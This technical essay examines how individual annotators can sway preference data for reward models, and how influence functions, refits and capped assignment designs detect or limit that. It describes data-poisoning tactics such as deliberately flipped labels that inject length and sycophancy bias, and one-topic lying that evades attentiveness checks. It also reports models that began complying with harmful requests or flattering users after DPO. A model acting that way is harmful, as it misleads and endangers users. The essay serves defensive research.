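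For the 169,352 comparisons in the HH data, √T is about 410. A single dishonest crowdworker with 6,800 labels, roughly the average for the prolific ones, could have supplied more than sixteen times that number. In Community Alignment, √T is about 480, and about seven median annotators would have to lie on every comparison to reach that number. These figures are only orders of magnitude because the theory leaves out constants, but they show how much the protection depends on how many labels one person supplies.

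Annotators can also give false answers by mistake. In *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024) model people whose judgement improves with practice, so that the error in round t is at most of order t^(ρ−1), for some ρ between 0 and 1. They prove that regret after T rounds can still be of order d · max(√T, T^ρ), which matches known lower bounds for arbitrary corruption of the same total size. With ρ = 0.75 and 10,000 rounds, T^ρ is 1,000 and √T is 100. Cheng and colleagues say this is only a hint that improving annotators are no easier to learn from than adversaries, because the earlier results concern different kinds of response and reward. Their own result is for responses that vary continuously and have a single best point.

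At the other extreme, Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, let preferences change arbitrarily from round to round. They measure regret against the response with the highest Borda score and prove that the lowest achievable regret for K responses and T comparisons is of order K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. With eight responses and a million comparisons, this expression equals 20,000, or 0.02 per comparison.

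None of these bounds ensures that answering honestly is in the annotator's interest. Hao and Duan prove such a result for a platform that hears from only one worker per round. Their selection rule keeps honest reporting optimal, and its total error exceeds the best worker's by order √T. But the platform must again learn the right answers later, and Liu and colleagues, who study careless annotators, point out that preference comparisons typically have no "true label". The bandit guarantees that count false answers also assume one true set of preferences, so an honest dissenter's answers count towards C, and the algorithm limits their influence as it would a liar's.

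### Annotators who write their own prompts

On open comparison platforms, people write a prompt, receive two responses and pick one. They can increase their influence on a topic by asking about it often, without lying.

Suppose 1,000 contributors each submit 100 comparisons. One asks only about religious consolation, and everyone else raises it at the same low rate. If the topic has its own feature and all comparisons about it are equally informative, that one contributor's share of the information about it is as follows.

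| How often others ask about the topic | Comparisons on the topic from everyone else | Enthusiast's share of the information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 91% |

The enthusiast provides 0.1% of the labels in each case. A developer who assigned the questions could predict such a share and change the plan, but here contributors determine the shares as they write prompts. Giving everyone the same limit on prompts doesn't prevent this.

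The guarantee for the pessimistic median does not apply here, because it requires each annotator's questions to be fixed and to cover every possible policy. Contributors who write prompts choose what their own questions cover, and the enthusiast's questions cover only one direction.

*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) studies comparisons that chatbot users make between responses to their own prompts. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally shows users two responses and asks which they prefer. Users are often the best judges of responses to their own questions, but they have little reason to compare them carefully. The platform can't use the standard quality checks because it doesn't control what users ask and can't require them to judge the same responses twice.

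Cai and Li propose generating the two responses with different models, one of which is known to be better. Careful users should prefer the better model more often than careless ones, who pick at random. If the better model wins a fraction μ of comparisons among careful users, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

1/2 + η · (μ − 1/2)

With μ = 0.7, a fully attentive user picks the better model 70% of the time and a careless one 50%. The platform estimates each user's η from their past choices and discards answers from users whose estimates are too low.

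The win rates alone can't separate attentiveness from topic. A user with η = 1 and μ = 0.6 picks the better model 60% of the time, and so does one with η = 0.2 and μ = 1. Cai and Li therefore assume in their main analysis that μ is known and the same for everyone, which is plausible if users ask about similar things. Where this assumption fails, they suggest grouping users or taking the prompts into account.

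The assumption is least plausible for people with unusual interests. Suppose the better model wins only 55% of the time on the topics one user asks about. With μ set to 0.7, that user would get an estimated η of 0.25 even if fully attentive, and the platform might discard their answers. A user who prefers the weaker model's style would look completely careless. But a strategic user could pass the check by judging ordinary prompts carefully and lying only on the topic they want to influence, because the estimate pools all of their choices.

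## How can an annotator's influence be checked once the answers are in?

The most direct check is to remove one annotator's answers, refit the model and see what changes. Influence functions estimate the result without refitting. They work well when many people have answered similar comparisons but fail when only one annotator's answers inform a direction, so a developer has to look for that case before labelling starts.

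### Leverage times surprise

How far an answer actually moves the fit depends on its leverage and on how surprising it is. In linear regression, where answers are numbers, the relation is exact. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, restate a formula from the 1970s for removing one answer:

change in the fitted weights = −M⁻¹ z · u / (1 − h)

Here M is the sum of z zᵀ, h is the leverage, and u is the residual (the answer minus its fitted value). The ratio u/(1 − h) is the answer's surprise, or how far it lies from the prediction of a model fitted to all the other answers. Multiplying the formula by z shows that the answer shifts its own fitted value by exactly leverage times surprise.

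Suppose an answer is 2 higher than the other answers would predict.

| Leverage | Shift in the fitted value | Residual that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The more an answer moves the fit, the smaller its residual is afterwards, so a developer who only looks for large residuals would miss the last answer in the table, which has the most influence.

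Cook's distance, which the statistician Dennis Cook proposed in 1977, combines an answer's leverage, h, and its surprise in one number. It is the sum of the squared changes in all the fitted values when the answer is removed, divided by the number of parameters times the noise variance. That sum equals h times the squared surprise.

The Bradley–Terry model has no exact formula, but an influence function gives an approximation. It calculates how the fit would change if one answer counted slightly less, then extrapolates to an answer that doesn't count at all. For any quantity f that depends on the weights, such as a reward difference, the estimate is

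change in f when the answer is removed ≈ −∇fᵀ M⁻¹ z (y − p)

where y is 1 if the annotator picked A and 0 otherwise, p is the fitted probability of A, and ∇f records how f responds to each weight. The information matrix M is also the Hessian of the loss, its matrix of second derivatives. (Any penalty adds to it.) Its inverse is large in directions about which the data provide little information, so an answer moves the fit further there.

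If A's fitted reward is 2 higher than B's, the residual is 0.12 for an annotator who picks A and −0.88 for one who picks B. Picking B, the surprising choice, therefore has about seven times as much influence. Dividing the estimated change in a reward difference by β gives the effect on the policy's log-odds.

This estimate leaves out the factor 1/(1 − h), which Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) restored in *Rescaled Influence Functions*. They tested both versions with logistic regression on five datasets of images, emails and sounds, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the examples. The ordinary estimate was usually too small, while the rescaled one closely matched the results of refitting the model. The ordinary estimate also understated the effect of removing a mislabelled picture of a car that they had added to the training data.

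The correction matters most when there are few labels per parameter. In the earlier calculation for the HH data, the average leverage was 0.024, so the ordinary estimate would be about 2% too small for a typical answer. With 3,072 features and 5,000 labels, the average leverage can reach 0.61, and the ordinary estimate would then be only 39% of the effect.

### Removing everything one annotator said

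Influence estimates are additive, so a developer can sum them over each annotator's answers. Suppose the ten comparisons about religious consolation split five to five, and one annotator gave some of the five answers in favour of the religious response and none of the five against it. The table shows how far the fitted weight on religious consolation falls when the developer removes that annotator's answers.

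| Answers removed | Annotator's share of the information | Sum of ordinary estimates | Sum of rescaled estimates | One Newton step | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.33 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.00 | infinite |

Both sums treat each removal as if the annotator's other answers were still there. A Newton step instead recalculates the information matrix without any of them:

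change in the weights ≈ −(M − M_i)⁻¹ · sum over annotator i's answers of z (y − p)

The ordinary sum uses M⁻¹ in place of (M − M_i)⁻¹. Along each eigenvector that defines the directional share, the Newton step is 1/(1 − s) times as large as the ordinary sum, where s is annotator i's share of the information in that direction. The sum is a good guide when s is 10%, but when s is 90% it is only a tenth of the Newton step.

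Removing several answers together can have a larger effect than the sum of removing each alone, which Hu and colleagues call amplification. They prove for linear regression that removing c identical answers, each with leverage h, has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one. Removing five answers with leverage 0.1 therefore has nine times the effect of removing one. The opposite can also happen. Removing either of two answers may lower a reward, while removing both lowers it less than removing just one of them.

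Rescaling each estimate doesn't solve either problem. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that the sum of rescaled estimates is close to the Newton step if different examples point in nearly unrelated directions. That condition is plausible for a random set of answers, but not for the answers of an annotator who judges many comparisons on one topic.

How much this matters in practice depends on the data. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, built 1,700 groups of examples in each of five datasets, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the data. Most groups were made up of examples that were similar in some way, so that removing them would change the model a lot. The summed estimates usually understated the effect of removing a group but ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. Koh and colleagues also show that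 this pattern isn't guaranteed. The estimate is far too small when few examples remain in the direction of the removed ones, and on artificial data it sometimes had the wrong sign.

They also applied the method to the crowdworkers behind MultiNLI, a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs. The summed estimate for each worker had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.86 with the actual effect of removing that worker. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict their influence on test performance. The most prolific worker wrote 35,000 examples, and retraining without that worker's examples made the model worse overall. Some workers improved performance on one genre of text and lowered it on another, so a single average can hide an annotator's influence on a topic. These workers wrote examples rather than judging responses, and the model was a simple classifier, so the correlations may differ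 for preference data.

Refitting often takes little compute. If the reward model is a linear layer on fixed features, each refit is a logistic regression, and a developer could run one for each of the 115 HH crowdworkers or even the 3,603 annotators in Community Alignment. If each refit means retraining a whole language model, the developer can use the summed estimates to choose whom to test, but should also test anyone with a high directional share, because the sum is least reliable for those annotators. Removing any data changes the model a little, so each refit also needs a baseline, such as a model trained without the same number of randomly chosen answers.

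### Finding biased labels

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied the method to a reward model built on Llama-3-8B. They estimated how each training label affected the loss on a small validation set of trusted comparisons, and treated a label as suspect if giving it more weight would raise that loss. The full Hessian for the 42 million trained parameters would have had over a quadrillion entries, so they approximated its inverse. They also compressed each gradient to about 65,000 numbers, which took 11 hours for 100,000 comparisons. Computing the influence scores took another 92 seconds.

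For the main test, they took 15,000 comparisons from the HH data and added a bias towards long responses by flipping 6.56% of the labels. In a second set of 15,000, they flipped 4.17% of the labels in favour of the more sycophantic response, as rated by two language models. The table shows the chance that each detector scores a random flipped label as more suspect than a random unflipped one. Guessing would give 0.5.

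| Detector | Length bias | Sycophancy bias |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on the validation loss | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Entropy of the reward model's prediction | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the validation examples | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Distance to the nearest validation examples | 0.58 | 0.53 |

At the same false-alarm rate, the influence scores also caught more flipped labels than GPT-4o, by 5.3% for length and 14.8% for sycophancy.

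Most alarms were still false, because flipped labels were rare. To catch 80% of the labels flipped for length, the detector also had to flag 34% of the rest. It therefore flagged about 790 flipped labels and 4,700 others, so only about one in seven flagged labels had been flipped. These scores can help choose labels for a second opinion, but they are too unreliable for deleting labels automatically.

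Min and colleagues then looked for length bias in the original HH labels. Four people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, judged the 100 most suspect comparisons without seeing the labels. They disagreed with the label, preferring the other response, in 47 comparisons, agreed with it in 38 and judged 15 to be ties. In a random sample of 100, they disagreed with 13 labels. The same test for sycophancy found 55 disagreements among the most suspect comparisons and 33 in the random sample. Since each HH prompt had only one annotator, some of these cases may be honest differences of opinion rather than labelling errors.

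### Who chooses the validation set?

To detect length bias, Min and colleagues used 2,629 validation comparisons in which annotators had preferred the shorter response, and the detector scored 0.80. With comparisons in which annotators had preferred the longer response, the score fell to 0.20, meaning the detector tended to rank the flipped labels as the least suspect. With validation comparisons from HelpSteer2, which has different kinds of prompts and responses, the score was 0.62.

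About 50 validation comparisons were enough for accurate detection, so the method needs little extra labeling, but the people who choose and answer those comparisons have a great deal of influence. If a developer deletes or flips every label the detector flags, those 50 or so answers can determine which of thousands of training labels are kept unchanged.

Flipping the labels with the worst scores can go too far. Min and colleagues flipped the worst 9.84% of labels, 1.5 times as many as they had corrupted. The retrained model's accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on the short-response validation set and fell by 6.9 points on the long-response one. Training on the original, uncorrupted labels raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the first set and lowered it by 3.1 points on the second. Min and colleagues suggest that the extra flips removed bias that was already in the HH data. But the extra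 flips may also have pushed the model towards short responses, since the short-response validation set contained only comparisons that short responses had won.

Min and colleagues also simulated an expert, Alice, who labels 432 comparisons, and a non-expert, Bob, who labels 8,218 and weighs qualities such as correctness and verbosity differently. Using the influence scores to adjust Bob's weights raised his agreement with Alice by 15.8 percentage points, from about 73%. This is useful if Alice is right, but if the annotators are supposed to represent a population, the same procedure would train dissenters to answer like whoever wrote the validation set.

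### Two votes out of 57,477

A developer can ask how few answers would have to be removed to change a conclusion, rather than starting from a particular annotator. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied this for public leaderboards in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. On leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, users vote between responses from two unnamed language models, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the votes gives each language model a score.

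Testing every small set of votes would take far too long, so Huang and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. Fit the scores and pick two models, one above and one below the cutoff (first and second place, for instance). Start with the closest pair.
2. Use influence functions to estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between them.
3. Drop the votes that contribute most to the gap, up to a set limit.
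4. Refit the scores without those votes and check whether the two models have swapped places.

For about 50,000 votes, this takes less than three minutes on a laptop. The refit rules out false alarms, but the method can miss fragile rankings. When several votes are similar, dropping any one of them may have little effect because the others remain, while dropping them all would have a large effect. Hu and colleagues show that removing votes one at a time and recalculating the estimates after each removal partly solves this problem.

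| Ranking | Votes or games dropped to change first place | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball teams | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The top two models on Chatbot Arena were both preview versions of GPT-4. The two decisive votes were very surprising because one of these models lost to much weaker ones, Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to judge which response a typical user would have preferred, and it picked the GPT-4 response both times.

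Dropping votes at random had much less effect. When Huang and colleagues dropped 1% of the votes on Chatbot Arena, or about 575, the top model stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On the other leaderboards, the top model never changed.

They offer two main explanations. First, narrow gaps between models make a ranking fragile. Changing first place took 38 votes when they excluded the second-placed model, and 63 when they excluded the second to fifth. Second, they think MT-bench is sturdier because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators, while the other leaderboards rely on prompts and votes from the public. MT-bench also compares only six models, so the gaps between them may be wider.

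The study concerns rankings, which can flip after a tiny change in scores, whereas a trained policy changes gradually. Suppose a model takes part in 4,000 evenly matched comparisons, which gives information of 1,000 about its score. Removing two losses with residuals of −0.9 raises its score by about 0.002. That could change which model ranks first, but if the score were used as a reward with β = 0.1, the same increase would change the policy's odds by only 2%.

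Huang and colleagues also dropped individual votes rather than all of an annotator's votes. MT-bench had 58 labellers, who cast about 58 votes each on average, so the 92 dropped votes were fewer than two average labellers would cast. But those 92 were chosen because they all favoured the same side, and few labellers would vote so one-sidedly, so removing any two labellers would probably have had less effect. On Chatbot Arena, one user could easily have cast both decisive votes.

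### Tracing a policy's behaviour to its data

Reward-model loss and leaderboard scores are only indirect evidence of what a policy will do. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, starts from observed behaviour instead. After DPO training, the open model OLMo 2 7B began to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". It had refused the same requests before training.

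For each of 150 harmful prompts, the researchers recorded the model's internal activations for a response from before DPO and one from after it, then averaged the differences. They calculated the same kind of difference between the preferred and rejected responses in each training pair and ranked the pairs by how closely they matched that average. Retraining without the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs reduced harmful responses by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs instead reduced them by 78%.

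Twenty language models wrote the responses in the training data. Leaving out every pair that involved the four worst models reduced harmful responses by 84%. This is close to a leave-one-annotator-out test, except that it groups the data by the model that wrote the responses. GPT-4o was the only grader. Each of the four ranking methods the researchers tried picked a different set of four models, so the result doesn't show which particular models were responsible.

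Once the labels are in, some of their effects can be predicted before training. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) describes a method that predicts which behaviours DPO will strengthen or weaken, with an R² of 0.9 against what the models learned. Goodfire used it to find, for example, a group of pairs that taught models to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics, but its attempts to remove that behaviour only partly worked. Goodfire sells the tool, but Sun, Conmy and Engels report similar evidence in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* They predicted from the preference data alone how DPO would change the values that Olmo-3-7B-Instruct expresses, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

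Tracing behaviour to data doesn't always work. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee studied behaviours that OLMo models pick up in supervised fine-tuning, where models learn to imitate example responses. They used language-model judges, probes and gradient-based methods to find the data responsible. For most behaviours, such as using bold type or telling users that their feelings are valid, removing the data these methods identified worked no better than removing data at random. Preference pairs may be easier to trace because each one contrasts two responses, but how well tracing works may also depend on the behaviour. A developer should therefore retrain without the suspect data before blaming that data or its annotators.

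None of these projects traced a policy's behaviour to individual human annotators. A developer who knows who labelled each pair could do this by adding up the scores for each annotator's pairs, then retraining without the labels from the annotators with the highest totals.

### The annotator who leaves no residual

Influence functions multiply by the residual, so they can't detect an annotator's influence when the residuals are zero. In a linear fit, this happens at a leverage of 1, as with the single comparison between C and D that joined two groups in the earlier example. If the annotator could answer with a number, the fit would match it exactly, whether they said C was better by 3 or D was better by 3. The influence function would be zero in both cases. The exact formula for removing the answer gives 0/0, because no other answer connects the groups.

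A Bradley–Terry model with the earlier penalty on large rewards, whose strength is λ, leaves a small residual. The table compares the ordinary influence estimate with the actual change when the developer removes the answer, which returns the gap to zero.

| λ | Fitted gap | Residual | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 1.63 |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 3.36 |

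An answer to an evenly split comparison has a residual of 0.5, so this answer looks less surprising than usual. Weakening the penalty makes the answer matter more but also makes it look more ordinary. The rescaled estimate gives the right change here only because it includes the leverage.

The problem is worse for an annotator with many answers. Suppose one person answers all ten comparisons about religious consolation and picks the religious response nine times. Without a penalty, the fitted probability is 0.9, so nine answers have a residual of 0.1 and one has a residual of −0.9. These sum to zero because a maximum-likelihood fit balances the residuals in every direction, and here they all come from the same person. The summed influence estimate therefore predicts no change in the weight on religious consolation if this annotator is removed, but the developer could then no longer estimate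 that weight at all.

If an annotator lied in nine answers and told the truth in the tenth, a check for surprising answers would flag only the truthful one.

The summed estimate is still zero with trusted validation comparisons, because they only change the number that the zero is multiplied by. But if the fitted model does badly on trusted comparisons about religious consolation, the developer knows that something is wrong with that part of the reward and can use the assignment records to see whose answers it came from.

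### What has to happen before labelling

Residuals, influence estimates and refits can wait until the answers are in. Four other steps can't, or cost much more later:

- **Look for sole control.** The developer should calculate everyone's directional share from the planned assignment and, if the questions are adaptive, recalculate the shares before each round.
- **Plan for at least three annotators in every direction that matters.** Suppose two people each judge the same pair ten times, and one picks A nine times while the other picks it once. The fit settles on 50%, and both look equally surprising. If a third person picks A eight times, the second annotator stands out, although they may still be the one who is right.
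- **Set aside trusted comparisons on each important topic.** The people who answer them should not be the annotators they will be used to check. Choosing them in advance also stops the developer from picking a validation set that makes unwelcome answers look harmful.
- **Record who answers what.** Without annotator IDs, nobody can calculate M_i or refit without one person.

If a developer discovers only after labelling that one annotator had sole control over a topic, the developer can still pay other people to answer comparisons on it. No analysis of the existing data can show what those people would have said.

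## How can questions be assigned to cap each annotator's share, and what does the cap cost?

A developer can cap each annotator's directional share by deciding in advance which questions each annotator answers. The cap loses no information if all annotators are equally consistent and any of them can answer any question, but it loses a lot when one annotator judges a topic much better than the others. It also fails if one person uses several accounts.

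The table lists five measures, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Measure | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on labels per annotator | One person gives half of all labels | One person gives all the labels on a rare topic |
| Several annotators per comparison | One person alone judges a topic | The same three people judge everything on a topic |
| Minimum probability for every pair | A single comparison joins two groups of responses | One person answers all the comparisons that join them |
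| Crossed assignment | A few people handle a topic between them | One very consistent annotator outweighs the rest |
| Explicit cap on directional share | All of the above | Several accounts work together |

### Limits on labels per annotator

The simplest rule limits each annotator to a set fraction of the labels. Such a rule would have restrained the prolific HH crowdworkers, who each gave about 4% of the labels. But with k annotators, the limit can't go below 1/k, and k is sometimes small. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of open reward models, fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months. Even an equal split would have given each of them more than 5% of the annotations.

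Evidence on whether equal workloads improve accuracy is mixed. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in machine translations and ranked the translation systems by the results. They then simulated many smaller studies from nearly 140,000 ratings and checked how often one study confirmed another's significant differences. Equal workloads gave more stable rankings for English–German, but very unequal workloads did better for English–Chinese.

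The English–Chinese raters disagreed more about single documents but less about which systems were best overall, so the ranking was much the same whichever rater did most of the work. The researchers still recommend equal workloads, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce differences between raters. Developers collecting preferences on contested topics have even less reason to expect annotators to be interchangeable.

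A label limit ignores what the labels are about. In the earlier example, the person who answered all ten comparisons about religious consolation supplied only 10% of the labels, so a 10% limit would still have let them decide that topic alone.

### Several annotators for each comparison

If r different people answer each comparison once, and all annotators are equally consistent, nobody's directional share can exceed 1/r. On each comparison, annotator i supplies either nothing or one of r equally weighted labels. Summing over comparisons gives vᵀM_i v ≤ (1/r) · vᵀM v for every direction v. The bound holds for any features, however rare, and the developer doesn't need to guess the rewards to use it.

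Capping each annotator's share at 10% this way takes ten labels per comparison, so 10,000 labels cover only 1,000 comparisons. Whether repeating labels is also worthwhile for accuracy depends on the data. Riley and colleagues found that rating n documents once consistently gave more stable rankings than rating n/2 documents twice.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, recommend more raters per item. They simulated tests that use human ratings to compare two AI models. One model behaved like the human raters, and the other had 30% of its answers altered at random. On DICES, a dataset of conversations that people rated for safety, the cheapest tests that could tell the models apart used 40 to 100 raters per conversation. On a dataset of toxic comments, one rater per comment was enough for several of their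 measures.

Having several people judge the same item helps most when they disagree a lot about each item, or when the developer wants to know the spread of opinion. If the items differ more than the people do, it is more useful to add new items. New items can often limit each person's influence too. When two comparisons have nearly the same feature difference, a second person's answer to the second comparison dilutes the first person's influence as much as their answer to the first comparison would. In the translation study, for example, each rater was the only one to judge certain documents, but no single rater determined how a system ranked.

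The extra labels have to come from different people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want language models to use memory, annotators who saw 75 comparisons a second time preferred the same response in only 68% of them. When their first preference had been slight, they did so in 58.6%. Asking the same person again averages out some of that noise, but it raises their share.

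Even with three annotators per comparison, a few people can have outsized influence on a topic. If the same three people judge every comparison about religion, each has a one-third share of those judgments, and any two of them can outvote the third.

### A minimum probability for every pair

Repeating comparisons doesn't help if the design leaves out the ones that matter. A floor gives every pair of responses at least a minimum probability of selection, p_min. Han, Luo and Xu prove that if pairs are selected at random, rewards stay within a fixed range, and n · p_min grows faster than (log n)², where n is the number of responses, then the estimates of all reward differences become accurate as n grows. This holds however uneven the selection probabilities are above p_min.

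*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) also uses a floor. It derives A-optimal probabilities for labelling each pair on a fixed budget, with lower probabilities for expensive pairs, and keeps every probability above a threshold the user picks.

In the earlier example with groups {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, nine pairs span the two groups. If each has a one-in-three chance of selection, an average of three comparisons join the groups, and the chance that none do is 2.6%. This makes it much less likely that the groups are joined by only one comparison, which would have leverage 1.

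A floor requires few extra labels. If a developer reserves 10% of the labels for the floor and uses the other 90% for the optimal design, M is at least 90% of its optimal value in every direction, so at most 11% more labels make up the loss. Often fewer are enough. Bailey and Cameron (2011), in *Using graphs to find the best block designs*, cite a theorem that applies here when responses are evenly matched. Above a certain number of comparisons, any D-optimal design uses every pair equally often, give or take one. The floor then matters only when the developer's guess about the rewards would exclude some pairs.

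However, a floor on pairs of responses doesn't affect who answers, so one annotator could get all three of the joining comparisons. A developer could add a second floor by assigning 10% of labels at random among ten annotators. But a specialist who would otherwise have answered everything on a topic would still dominate it, with 91% of the labels.

### The same mix for everyone

Crossed assignment also removes the dominance. It works with any design, by dividing the labels for each comparison equally among k equally consistent annotators. Each M_i is then M/k, so every annotator has a share of 1/k in every direction. No assignment can make the largest share smaller, because the shares in any direction add up to 1. M doesn't change, so the developer loses no information. The shares also stay at 1/k if the guessed rewards are wrong, because an error changes every annotator's weights in the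 same way.

In the fully crossed DICES dataset, all 123 raters judged all 350 conversations. If the raters are equally consistent, each contributes 0.8% of the information in every direction. This design took 43,050 ratings, enough to rate 43,050 different conversations once each.

Most projects can't afford this, so they cross *kinds* of comparison instead of individual ones. How well that works depends on the number of features. If feature differences vary independently and at random, a standard result on random matrices gives an annotator's directional share as approximately

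(√(a(1 − b)) + √(b(1 − a)))²

where a is the annotator's fraction of the labels and b is the number of features divided by the total number of labels. Suppose the 115 HH crowdworkers had divided the 169,352 comparisons equally and at random. Each would have given 0.87% of the labels, but with 4,096 features, each would have had a directional share of about 6%. A prolific worker with 4% of the labels would have had about 12%.

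The developer could bring every annotator's share down to 0.87% by sending the same 1,473 comparisons to all 115 people. But this exact crossing would limit coverage, because those comparisons could inform at most 1,473 of the 4,096 features.

### Block designs when nobody can answer everything

Annotators may be able to handle only some topics. Statisticians faced the same problem in farm trials, where a field had room for only a few of the crop varieties under test. They solved it with the balanced incomplete block design, in which every pair of varieties appears together in the same number of fields.

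For preference data, annotators correspond to fields and topics to varieties. Suppose there are ten annotators and six topics, and each annotator can take three topics. There is a balanced design in which five annotators judge each topic and every pair of topics shares two annotators. If each topic has its own feature and annotators divide their labels evenly among their topics, the highest directional share is 20%.

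Bailey and Cameron explain that when a balanced design exists, it is A-, D- and E-optimal among designs with the same numbers of blocks and varieties and the same block size. The theorem assumes that each block raises or lowers all its measurements by a constant, as when a harsh rater gives every response a lower score. In a comparison, harshness affects both responses equally and cancels out. Balance therefore matters less for the precision of comparisons than for that of ratings, but it is still a convenient way to spread topics across annotators.

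Balanced designs often don't exist, because they require at least as many blocks as varieties and numbers that satisfy divisibility conditions. *Near-Balanced Incomplete Block Designs with An Application to Poster Competitions* (2018) describes a university contest with over 200 posters and around 100 judges, who score five posters each. There are too few judges for exact balance, and each poster gets about two and a half scores on average. Some judges also fail to appear, and others turn up unannounced. Labelling projects lose and gain annotators too, so a developer would do better to cross the work in small batches than to rely on one plan for the whole project.

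However, the batches shouldn't each have their own annotators. In the toxic-comment data, a separate set of people rated each batch of 20 comments. When Pandita and colleagues took this into account, the number of ratings needed to tell two models apart doubled for some measures and rose fivefold, from 500 to 2,500, for others. A calculation that treats the ratings as unrelated overstates how informative the data are.

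The breakdown number is also a quick test for weak points. For pairwise comparisons, it is the smallest number of comparisons whose removal splits the design into unconnected parts. When each of eight responses appears in three comparisons, the best designs have a breakdown number of 3. If the developer instead compares seven of the responses only with the eighth, once each, the number is 1. To apply the test to annotators, the developer can count the fewest annotators whose removal splits the design. A result of 1 means that one annotator alone determines how two groups of responses compare.

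Crossed assignment equalises shares only if annotators are equally consistent. If ten people answer the same mix of questions and one has s = 2 while the rest have s = 1, that person contributes 31% of the information instead of 10%.

### The cap as a constraint on the design

An explicit cap deals with unequal consistency directly. Let n_ic be the number of labels annotator i gives on comparison c, and let w_ic = s² · p(1 − p) be the weight of each. Then

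M_i = sum over c of n_ic · w_ic · z_c z_cᵀ

and M is the sum of all the M_i. The cap requires that vᵀM_i v ≤ τ · vᵀM v for every annotator i and every direction v, which limits each directional share to τ. In matrix terms, τM − M_i must have no negative eigenvalues.

If the developer holds the weights fixed, every entry of τM − M_i is a linear function of the numbers n_ic. The cap is then a linear matrix inequality, and the allocations that satisfy it form a convex set. The D-optimal objective, log det M, is concave. The whole problem is therefore convex:

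maximise log det M, subject to τM − M_i ⪰ 0 for every i, sum of n_ic = n, and n_ic ≥ 0

Here ⪰ 0 means "has no negative eigenvalues". In a convex problem every local optimum is a global one, so standard solvers can find the best allocation. This formulation is a derivation from standard results in optimal design and convex optimisation, not a tested method for preference data. A developer could solve it as follows:

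1. Estimate p and s from a pilot round and compute the weights.
2. Group similar comparisons into kinds, and set n_ic to zero wherever an annotator can't judge a kind.
3. Find the best allocation without the cap.
4. For each annotator, find the direction v in which their share is largest. If it exceeds τ, add the constraint vᵀM_i v ≤ τ · vᵀM v for that one direction and solve again. With v fixed, this is an ordinary linear constraint. Repeat until everyone is within the cap, up to a small tolerance.
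5. Round the allocation to whole numbers of labels and check the shares again.

When the choice of questions depends on earlier answers, a simpler version may be enough. Liu and colleagues' algorithm chooses both the comparison and the annotator, but it doesn't limit how many comparisons each annotator gets. After a varied starting set, the developer could have it skip any assignment that would put an annotator over the cap.

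Three limits apply to any solution. The cap can't be lower than 1/k. Every direction needs at least 1/τ people who can judge it, so a 20% cap requires at least five people. Some label always has leverage of at least d/n, so a cap of τ requires at least d/τ labels. With 4,096 features and a 1% cap, that is 409,600 labels, more than twice the size of the HH data. A developer with fewer labels could apply the cap only to a list of important directions, but one annotator might then control a direction that isn't on the list.

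The guarantee also depends on how accurate the weights are. Suppose a developer sets every p(1 − p) to 1/4, but reward differences actually range up to 2. The true weights then lie between 0.105 and 0.25, so an annotator's planned share of 10% could be as high as 21%.

### Caps on who sees what

Academic conferences have a related problem, because reviewers who bid for particular papers can try to get a friend's paper accepted or a rival's rejected. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) caps the probability that any reviewer gets any given paper. The method finds the best probabilities with a linear program, then randomly draws an assignment that matches them and stays within each reviewer's workload limit. The same drawing procedure could help with the rounding in step 5.

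For a machine-learning conference with 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers, capping each reviewer's chance of getting any given paper at 50% kept 90.8% of the best possible match between papers and reviewers' expertise. In a simulation, a dishonest reviewer with the eighth-best match for a paper never got it without bidding. By bidding for that paper and against all others, the reviewer could get it every time under the usual method and half the time under the cap.

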